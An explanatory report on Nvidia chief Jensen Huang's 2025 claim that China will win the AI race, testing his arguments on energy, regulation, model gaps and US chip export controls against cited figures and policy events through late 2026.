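# Jensen Huang's warning that China will win the AI race, and the dispute over chip export controls

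## What did Jensen Huang say about China, and what was the dispute about?

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. On 5 November 2025, on the sidelines of a Financial Times conference in London, he told the newspaper that "China is going to win the AI race", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*. Hours later Nvidia released a milder statement in his name, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was "vital that America wins by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide".

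Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion only the week before, so almost anything Huang said would have made news. He also had a stake in the dispute. For months he had pressed Washington to loosen the export controls that kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. These rules forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. Supporters say the controls protect the American lead in AI, while Huang says they erode it.

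### What Nvidia sells and what governments had restricted

Nvidia began in 1993 as a maker of graphics chips for PC games. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, performs a huge number of calculations at the same time, which is what AI needs. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers using a large set of examples. Running the finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic for every piece of output. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the company's turn to AI to 2012, when researchers in Toronto used its chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. Huang has described the data-centre version of Nvidia's GPU as a two-ton machine with 1.5 million parts that draws 200,000 watts and costs $3 million.

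AI developers call the total processing power they have "compute", and they rarely have enough of it. A laboratory with more compute can train stronger models and serve more users. Much of the world's AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a team that moves to another maker's chips has to rework its code. This difficulty of switching, known as lock-in, is why Huang talks so much about "winning developers".

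The American restrictions date from October 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Washington has cited the risk of giving China a military advantage, as Business Recorder's *Nvidia’s Huang warns China will ‘win the AI race’* (2025) notes. The controls covered the A100 and the H100, then Nvidia's leading products, so the company designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. By 2025 the most important of these was the H20.

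In the spring of that year, the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Fortune (2025) put the cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion. The White House reversed the decision in July, after Huang had met the president, and the Commerce Department appears to have begun issuing licences in August. In return, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China.

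By then Chinese officials had raised security concerns about the H20, and Nvidia paused its production in August. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the US needs to 'go compete'* describes a reported order from China's internet regulator that barred some of the country's biggest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for them. It also mentions a reported rule that Chinese data centres must get at least half their chips from domestic makers. Combs, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, cites a Reuters report that Beijing had barred American chips from state-funded data centres entirely. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Some observers suspected that Beijing was bargaining for better chips than the H20.

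The better chips were Blackwell, Nvidia's leading generation in late 2025, and Huang's effort to sell them to China went badly in the days before the London conference. Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea at the end of October. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had at first wanted to discuss Huang's request to sell a new generation of chips to China, and that senior officials had opposed it. On 1 November Hawkins and Xiao (2025) reported in *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China* that Huang was still hopeful. In an interview aired the next day, Trump reserved the most advanced Blackwell chips for American customers. On 4 November the White House press secretary said that selling them to China was "not something we're interested in". Huang made his prediction the next day.

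Besides the American refusal, Beijing's attitude towards Nvidia was also an obstacle. Huang gave it as the reason the company had not applied for licences to sell Blackwell in China.

### What the Financial Times quoted and what others added

According to other outlets, Huang gave the newspaper three reasons for his warning. He said that "cynicism" was holding the West back, that American states were considering rules that could add up to "50 new regulations", and that Beijing was subsidising energy so that local companies could afford to run Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Mediaite's *Nvidia Chief Makes Blunt Prediction on Who Will Win AI Race* quotes him as saying, "Power is free."

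That list does not include export controls. Axios and Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks after saying 'China is going to win'* mention them only as background to the remark. CNBC's report, which circulates as Newsio's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang softens his ‘China will win the AI race’ remark*, suggests that Huang was turning to other concerns now that his access to China was frozen. Within a week, however, *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Huang had cited "export restrictions" alongside Western cynicism. The introduction to *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) attributed two further points to him, China's research talent and the risk that the chip ban would spur Beijing to close the gap.

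The link most likely comes from a speech Huang gave the week before. *China Will Win AI Race Says Jensen Huang* (Shah and Dey, 2025) sets the London remark beside his October speech to Nvidia's developer conference in Washington, where he said that America needed to be in China "to win their developers" and that a policy that lost half the world's AI developers "hurts us more". Reporters seem to have made the connection themselves, but they based it on things Huang had said. The softened statement, with its "winning developers worldwide", closely echoes the October speech. Anyone who wants to quote Huang against export controls has many better remarks to use than the London one.

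CNBC could not independently verify the quotation, and the other reports rely on the Financial Times. But Nvidia did not deny it in its statement, and neither did Huang when John Hamre, his host at a Washington think tank, raised it a month later. "It was a very good headline," Huang replied, according to the transcript in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He then complained that the headline had left out "the disclaimer part, the foundation part". He did not say what the disclaimer was, so nobody can be sure how he meant the prediction. If the disclaimer was something like "unless America changes course", he was giving a warning, which would fit the statement from the same evening.

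The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party responded to Huang's "nanoseconds" remark by saying that China had been "in Nvidia's backyard" for years, and it accused the company of helping a blacklisted Chinese firm.

### Who is ahead, according to Huang

Huang's ranking of the United States and China has changed considerably. Fortune reported that on a visit to Washington in the spring of 2025, he said China was "right behind us" and "very, very close". He also called the contest a "long-term, infinite race".

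Huang used the "nanoseconds" phrase in September on the investment podcast BG2, where he was talking about hardware. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he lists claims he has heard about China: that it could never build AI chips, that it can't manufacture, and that it is two or three years behind. "Come on," he says. "They're nanoseconds behind us." Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China is ‘nanoseconds behind’ the US in chipmaking* took this as a claim about chipmaking, which is the natural reading. The November statement extended the phrase to AI as a whole and introduced it with "as I have long said."

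At the October conference in Washington, Huang said that America could lose the race but added, "we are well ahead today." In December, at the think tank, he split AI into five layers and compared the two countries on each. He said the United States was "generations ahead" on chips and perhaps six months ahead on the best models, while China led on energy, the speed of building data centres and open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

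Huang sounded more confident in 2026. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "The United States is ahead," and put American compute at a hundred times that of anywhere else. In July, Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* quoted him rejecting the idea of "a race with an endpoint". He saw "zero possibility" that China would run American companies off the road. In December he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee and faced questions about the smuggling of American chips into China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said, "America must win the global AI competition."

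Some of these statements are easy to reconcile. A country can be "well ahead today" even if its rival is "going to win," and it can lead in chips while trailing in electricity. "America must win" expresses a goal rather than an assessment of which country is ahead.

Huang's claims about chips are harder to reconcile. In September 2025 he said China was nanoseconds behind, and in December he said it was several generations behind. The September remark was plainly about time, because he was mocking an estimate of two or three years. A charitable reader could still take it to be about China's ability to manufacture, which Huang warned against underrating in December. But he also said at the December event that Nvidia brings out a new generation every year, so several generations would be several years, roughly the estimate he had mocked.

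"Well ahead" and "nanoseconds behind" also can't both describe the state of AI as a whole, and they were said only about a week apart. In the same week, Huang's forecast hardened from "can lose" to "going to win". America's power supply did not change in those few days, but the White House publicly ruled out Blackwell sales. Axios attributed the outburst to frustration with calls for regulation, while Combs connected it with the Blackwell refusal. The timing doesn't establish his motive, but it is a reason to doubt that the London remark was a considered estimate.

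Huang had called the AI race infinite well before November 2025, and a race with no end has no winner, so his flat prediction that China will win doesn't fit his earlier description. When he talks of winning, he usually seems to mean one of two things. More often, he means that the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. Axios reported that he wanted the United States to take 80% of the global AI market, and the first principle in his Senate statement is that the world's AI infrastructure should be American. At other times, he means that a country puts AI to use fastest and most widely. He made that case at the think tank with the example of electricity, and again on a podcast in September 2026, according to 林 (2026), in *黄仁勋播客现场突然接到特朗普电话，怒斥AI末日论纯属瞎编*, a report for a Chinese news site. Many people will have understood the headline to mean that China will have the best model,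 which is different from both.

Huang's first claim is a forecast that China will win the AI race because of its cheap power, light regulation and friendlier attitude to the technology. His second is that American export controls make a Chinese victory more likely. He made a broader version of this second claim in an October interview with the trading firm Citadel Securities, warning that what harms China can often harm America too, and sometimes more (Ma, 2025). The two claims need to be tested separately because neither implies the other. China might win because of cheap electricity even if the controls slow it down, in which case lifting them would only make it win sooner. Or the United States might stay ahead for decades even if the controls do it more harm than good.

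## Is China ahead in energy, regulation and AI models?

Huang gave his fullest comparison of the two countries in December 2025, covering energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He put America ahead in chips and, by about six months, in the best models, and China ahead in almost everything else. In the CSIS transcript, he said China has twice as much energy as the United States and that its supply is "growing straight up". He said an American data centre takes about three years from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer, while the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend". On applications, he said 80% of Chinese people would expect AI to do more good than harm, and that in America it would be "the other way around".

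Chips aside, most of these comparisons are right about which country is ahead, though several are exaggerated. A lead in a layer matters only if that layer is holding the other country back.

### Cheap power and available power

Huang was right about electricity. China's consumption passed 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than double the American figure, and the gap is widening. In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. Those numbers somewhat overstate China's lead, because most of its new capacity was solar and wind, which reach full output only part of the time. Based on figures from the energy think tank Ember, China's electricity demand grew about five times as much as America's in 2024, while China added about eight times as much capacity.

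But most of that electricity goes to factories and homes. The International Energy Agency (2025) estimated in *Energy and AI* that the United States accounted for 45% of the electricity used by data centres worldwide in 2024, and China for 25%. American data centres therefore used nearly twice as much electricity as Chinese ones, although the United States generated less than half as much overall.

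Huang also told his hosts that energy costs "four to eight times" as much in America as in China, but the price gap looks much smaller. In the week of his London remark, the Financial Times reported that subsidies were cutting the electricity price for data centres using Chinese chips to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. American industrial users were paying about 9.1 cents on average.

Huang has described an Nvidia machine that draws 200 kilowatts and costs $3 million. Running at full power for four years, it would use about 7 million kilowatt-hours. That electricity would cost $638,000 at the American price, or 21% of the machine's purchase price, and $392,000 at the subsidised Chinese price, or 13%. The Chinese operator would save about $245,000, or 8% of the purchase price. These figures leave out cooling, which would raise both bills, and idle hours, which would lower them.

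That saving is substantial, but a delay costs more. If the machine has a useful life of four years, each year without a grid connection wastes $750,000 of its purchase price, three times the Chinese saving, before counting lost revenue. That is also more than the owner would save if Chinese power were free, as Huang told the Financial Times it was. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, similarly found that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a data centre one year sooner.

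The stronger version of Huang's energy argument is about availability, and it has good support. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit on expanding American compute, and makes "speed-to-power", roughly how soon a new site can get its electricity, the central question. Nolan noted that Microsoft had GPUs "sitting in inventory" because it could not find the power to run them. Fortune (2025) reported that the technology analyst Rui Ma returned from a tour of China's AI industry saying that people there regarded power for data centres as a "solved problem". Ma told the magazine she is not an energy expert, and she was reporting what insiders had said, but their view is consistent with the generation figures.

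### How fast each country builds

Huang gave a building time for a Chinese hospital but not for a Chinese data centre. He presumably had in mind the emergency hospitals that Wuhan built from prefabricated units in about ten days in early 2020. Those are a poor guide to how quickly China can build a data centre, which is full of cooling equipment and needs a high-voltage supply. Not every American project takes three years, either. Elon Musk's company xAI says it got its first Memphis supercomputer running in 122 days in 2024, though it used an empty factory instead of constructing a new building.

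A country can also open many data centres each year even if each takes years to build, because many projects run at once. Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*, reported Huang's estimate alongside one from Raul Martynek, the head of the data-centre company DataBank, who expected 5 to 7 gigawatts to come online in the United States in the following year. At Martynek's figure of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, that capacity would cost $50 billion to $105 billion to build. The Carnegie Endowment ranked the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive countries, largely because big projects move fastest there. But a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

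China's rush to build computing capacity has also caused problems. MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese press accounts, reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built capacity was unused.

Compute requires energy, chips and buildings, so a country with plenty of power but few good chips can end up with less compute than a country with the opposite problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of the American share may be sitting unused in Microsoft's warehouses, but the sevenfold lead is large enough to allow for that. The two advantages Huang saw in China had not yet outweighed the American advantage in chips. They could later, if a lack of power stops American growth while China gets enough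 chips. Whether China can get them depends on export controls.

### Regulation

Huang also complained in London about American rules, and feared "50 new regulations" from the states. By December 2026, three states had passed laws aimed specifically at developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the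 law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

These are mostly disclosure requirements, and they apply to a handful of very rich companies. New York's maximum fine for a first violation would cover the cost of at most a tenth of a megawatt of data centre capacity at Martynek's prices.

Chinese developers face more intrusive rules. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Its model must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that the state considers subversive. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test their models on at least 2,000 questions and check that the models refuse at least 95% of a separate set that they ought to refuse. Since September 2025, China has also required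 visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Neither California nor New York requires a company to clear a model's political content before release.

Huang's premise is wrong if it means that China regulates AI models more lightly. The Chinese rules do have a large gap, because they don't cover research or a company's internal use, so a laboratory can train any model it likes and deal with the regulator only at launch. Huang's worry about a patchwork also has some basis, since American states also legislate on deepfakes and automated hiring, and fifty slightly different sets of duties would cost more to follow than one. But the rules that slow America down are mainly those on land and power lines, and his premise holds up better for data centres. Nolan observed that Chinese companies benefit from streamlined procedures there, while American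 companies face a fragmented system.

### The gap between the models

Researchers usually measure how far Chinese models lag American ones by taking a Chinese model's test score, finding the first American model that reached it, and counting the days between the two. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a general index of ability for open-weight models, the kind Huang calls open-source. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's own index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* These studies compare open models with closed ones, which is nearly a comparison of China with America, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

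The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese and American models directly. It tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI, 2026).

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 2 months |
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | about 3 months |
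| Epoch AI, general ability | average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, general ability | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | about 8 months |

Huang's "six months" falls well within this range. The two rows for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the estimate depends on who chose the tests. The model was two months behind on DeepSeek's tests and eight months behind on CAISI's. DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which it did well, while CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. The Chinese model scored 97% on a competition-mathematics test, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were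 44% and 78%. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because it fixed its tests beforehand.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the next release, then drops. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when by Raschka's count it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and counting from that date would shorten the lag at release to 52 days. For a few weeks that autumn, Kimi ranked second on one widely used index, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and the gap widened again.

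All of these figures cover models that outsiders can use. Leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, and Raschka points out that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. Anthropic limits access to its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos, and Huang told Axios that it should drop the restriction. Chinese companies may also have private models. But the published lags probably understate the American lead in what laboratories can build, even if they are quite accurate for what customers can buy.

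Huang was also right about open models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi. Nolan cited a report from the investment firm a16z that China had overtaken the United States in downloads. Chinese models are often cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

For Huang's forecast, the change in the gap matters more than its current size. DeepSeek-R1 arrived in January 2025 with a lag of 130 days, Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 95, and K3.1 Pro with 64. AISI also saw the gap in cybersecurity narrow from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025. Both trends support Huang's forecast. Yet following closely is easier than overtaking, particularly if, as OpenAI and Anthropic allege, Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American ones.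 A company that learns this way can stay a few months behind indefinitely, but it needs something else to get ahead.

### Attitudes and use

Huang named no poll for his 80% figure, but it was close. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. The American figure was much lower, at 39%, but still about double the 20% implied by Huang's phrase "the other way around". Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample overrepresents educated city dwellers.

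Huang cares about attitudes because he thinks they drive adoption, and that "whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution." So far, enthusiasm has not clearly led to wider adoption. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* put the share of working-age people using generative AI in late 2025 at about 28% in the United States and 16% in China. Microsoft has little data on Chinese apps, so it may have undercounted users there. China's official internet registry, CNNIC, reported 515 million users by mid-2025, more than a third of the population. But even on Microsoft's figures, China has more than twice as many users as the United States, because it has over four times as many working-age people. It is unclear whether "first and most" refers to the share of people using AI or the total number.

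## Do export controls strengthen China's AI industry or hold it back?

Huang also claims that export controls help China. He gave his longest defense of this claim in his April 2026 interview with Patel, who said he was undecided about chip sales and was playing devil's advocate.

Critics of export controls argue that China can already make adequate AI chips and has enough electricity to make up for their weakness by using more of them. In their view, keeping Nvidia out hands its customers to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, without depriving China of AI. Huawei then uses the revenue to grow and improve, while Chinese programmers stop writing for CUDA and Chinese laboratories tune their open-weight models to Chinese chips. Since anyone can download those models, they expect people in India, Africa and the Middle East to buy the chips that run them best, much as many countries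 bought Huawei's 5G equipment.

### Can China make enough chips?

China's best chipmakers use a 7-nanometre process, which is older and coarser than Nvidia's. Huang told Patel that such chips are "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H200. "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" he said, and asked why China couldn't put four or ten times as many chips together. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang answered, "Millions." A month later, Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* quoted him making the same point more strongly.

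Huang has a point about the quality of Chinese chips. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for the controls but puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 80% of the H200's advertised processing power. DeepSeek researchers found that in practice the 910C performed about 60% as well as the H100, a close relative of the H200. That could be acceptable to a buyer with cheap electricity.

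China doesn't have enough advanced chips. Export controls also cover chipmaking equipment, and they keep China from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. According to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), SMIC, the country's top chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Prices also reflect the shortage. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

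The economics writer Noah Smith objects in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026) that no one would pay Nvidia's prices if AI companies could do just as well by wiring together cheap old chips. Smith also notes that Huang himself described Chinese researchers as "limited in compute" in the same interview.

A small producer can overtake a large one if it grows faster for long enough. Suppose Chinese output starts at 5% of the leader's and doubles every year, while the leader's grows by 25%. China's output relative to the leader's then grows by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6, each year. It must rise twentyfold for China to catch up, which takes a little over six years. Changing the leader's growth to 20% or 30% moves that date by about half a year.

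The weak assumption is the leader's growth rate. Patel told Huang that Nvidia had been more than tripling the computing power it supplied each year, and Huang didn't dispute it. If the leader's computing power triples each year while a rival's doubles, a rival that starts with 5% of the leader's computing power has 3.3% after one year and 2.2% after two.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same decline. It puts the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2% in 2027. The figures come from McGuire, who rounds them to 5% and 2%. He multiplied the number of AI chips each company would make in a year by their advertised processing power, so "capacity" is a slightly misleading word. The figures are from his most generous scenario, which assumes that Huawei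 made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate.

| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's share of Nvidia's number | Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

So Huang's "millions" and McGuire's 2% can both be right. Huawei is quickly making more chips but still losing ground in computing power, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Under Huawei's published plans, its 2026 chips would be less powerful than the 910C. In McGuire's middle scenario, Huawei starts below 3% and falls to 1%. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* similarly puts a reported 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips in a year at less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors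 produce.

McGuire's figures are forecasts, and they leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon, but they also leave out Google, which would add more to the American side. More importantly, Nvidia can't triple its output forever. Once its growth slows to 25% a year, China would gain ground if it could keep doubling its own output, but starting from about 2%, it would need roughly eight years to catch up.

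### Does a closed market make Huawei stronger?

In May 2025 Huang called the controls "a failure", according to DW, because companies that couldn't get Nvidia's chips would use the second best. He later pointed Patel to Huawei's record year and to a run of stock-market listings by Chinese chip companies.

Many people outside Nvidia agree with Huang. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting China off from American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a "whole-of-nation effort" to become independent of Western chip technology. According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Chinese companies that once preferred American chips increasingly design their products for Chinese hardware.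 Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, but its rivals in America and continental Europe got the technology anyway.

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before these controls, though. Its Made in China 2025 plan, released in 2015, aimed to replace foreign technology in chips and other industries. The controls may have made that goal more urgent and given private companies a reason to pursue it.

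More customers also help a company only if it can increase production. With SMIC nearly full and buyers waiting a year, Huawei's sales are limited by manufacturing capacity rather than demand. That makes the controls on chipmaking equipment more important to Huang's argument than he acknowledges. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, opposes broad chip bans and says they speed up China's rise, but it calls coordinated limits on equipment "a far more effective way" to slow China down. Smith notes that hardly anyone disputes the equipment controls.

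Huang expects the Chinese to get past 7 nanometres because "they're good at manufacturing". If they do, Huawei will be able to serve the customers Nvidia has lost, and those customers' money will have helped to pay for the breakthrough. This is the best version of his case, but it is about the 2030s. Patel was worried about "these few critical years", when AI might become dangerous. Someone who wants to delay China for five years can accept everything Del Sozzo and colleagues say about textile machinery and still support export controls.

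### Would developers leave CUDA for good?

Huang said half the world's AI developers are in China and that developers rarely abandon a computing platform they have built on. Patel countered that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in, and that Chinese electric cars and phones were thriving. Huang replied, "We are not a car," meaning that drivers can change brands far more easily than programmers can change chips.

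Still, AI laboratories do run their models on different companies' chips. Patel pointed out that Anthropic uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Huang answered that this takes a lot of work, and that buyers in poorer countries will want whatever runs well "out of the box". His answer is fair for small customers, who can't afford teams of engineers to rewrite code.

But the harder it is to switch, the more work the controls force on Chinese developers now. And if switching is easy, America can win them back later. Huang's argument requires that developers can leave CUDA and are unlikely to return. This could happen, because a laboratory with no access to Nvidia chips must rewrite its code, and would then have little reason to switch again. It hadn't happened by April 2026, three and a half years after the first controls. Speaking of China's open-source AI, Huang told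 Patel, "Today it's built on the American tech stack, Nvidia's."

The final step, in which Chinese chips spread abroad, requires China to have chips to spare. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. One planned American sale of 35,000 Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates would provide half as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2025 output, even on his generous assumptions. He thinks selling H200s to China would bring about the outcome Huang fears, because Chinese companies could then spare their own chips for use overseas.

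Huang told Patel that policies like the chip controls had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world. The dates don't fit, because Washington didn't cut Huawei off from American technology until 2019. Lucent, once the leading American maker of telephone equipment, merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola agreed to sell most of its network business to Nokia Siemens in 2010. Huawei won its foreign customers with cheap, good equipment that it could supply in large quantities, which it can't yet do with its AI chips.

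### What would more chips do for China?

Patel's main objection, which doesn't depend on Huawei, was that more compute lets a country train stronger models and run more copies of them, so every chip sold has a downside. His example was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had just withheld from public release because it could find thousands of serious flaws in software. He argued that because an American laboratory built such a model first, American companies had time to repair their systems. The number of copies also matters, because a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

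Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader version of this argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and could happen by 2026 or 2027, and he thought well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many. Patel also quoted Amodei's comparison of chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". He also complained that the policy gave up a whole market "for the benefit of one company", and Anthropic does compete with Chinese laboratories.

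Other supporters of the controls don't have that conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was among the officials who opposed Huang's request to allow Blackwell sales, arguing that they would threaten national security. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* asks why a country that is winning would give its main adversary exactly what it needs to catch up.

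Huang replied that Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, which China already had, and that the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other. Patel said he wasn't claiming that there was a threshold, only that each additional chip helps. Huang had come close to conceding the downside a few minutes earlier, when he said "of course we're going to send them compute" and asked, "So what?" But when Patel asked him directly to acknowledge it, he named a different one, the loss of the world's second-largest market.

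Before that exchange, Patel had asked how Huang could say both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were far better and that China would do the same things without them. Huang saw no conflict. Without a better option, he said, "you'll take the only choice you have."

This is consistent as a description of customers, who often settle for their second choice, but it doesn't show that China would be equally capable either way. If Nvidia's chips are better, Chinese laboratories will get more done with them. Huang tried to say that "better" meant easier to program, not more powerful, but saving researchers' time also speeds up AI development. The sales would therefore make a difference to China, though Huang can still argue that they benefit America more.

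### What Washington and Beijing did next

A month after the London remark, Huang got much of what he had asked for. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the peak processing performance of the best one Nvidia could previously export to China. Allowing H200 exports cut that ratio to 3.54. McGuire warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more new compute that year than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

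Reuters reported in May that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. Beijing was approving imports case by case, and each company had to keep most of the chips its US license allowed outside the mainland.

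AsiaOne reported that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping them. If DeepSeek's 60% figure is right, the Hong Kong stockpile could do the work of a million Ascend 910Cs, the total number of chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026 under McGuire's middle scenario.

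McGuire had interpreted Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic. That is harder to believe now that Beijing has held back the better chip too. Huang offered a simpler explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). He said the obstruction didn't surprise him because China wanted its own technology to develop.

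Beijing evidently agrees with Huang that keeping Nvidia out helps Chinese chipmakers. But this undermines his case for lifting the controls, because Washington can't win back Chinese developers that way if Beijing itself keeps Nvidia's chips out. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for running finished models. Under that arrangement, China gets American compute where it needs it most, and Huawei keeps much of the market.

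Washington then tightened its rules again. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which the controls allowed. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

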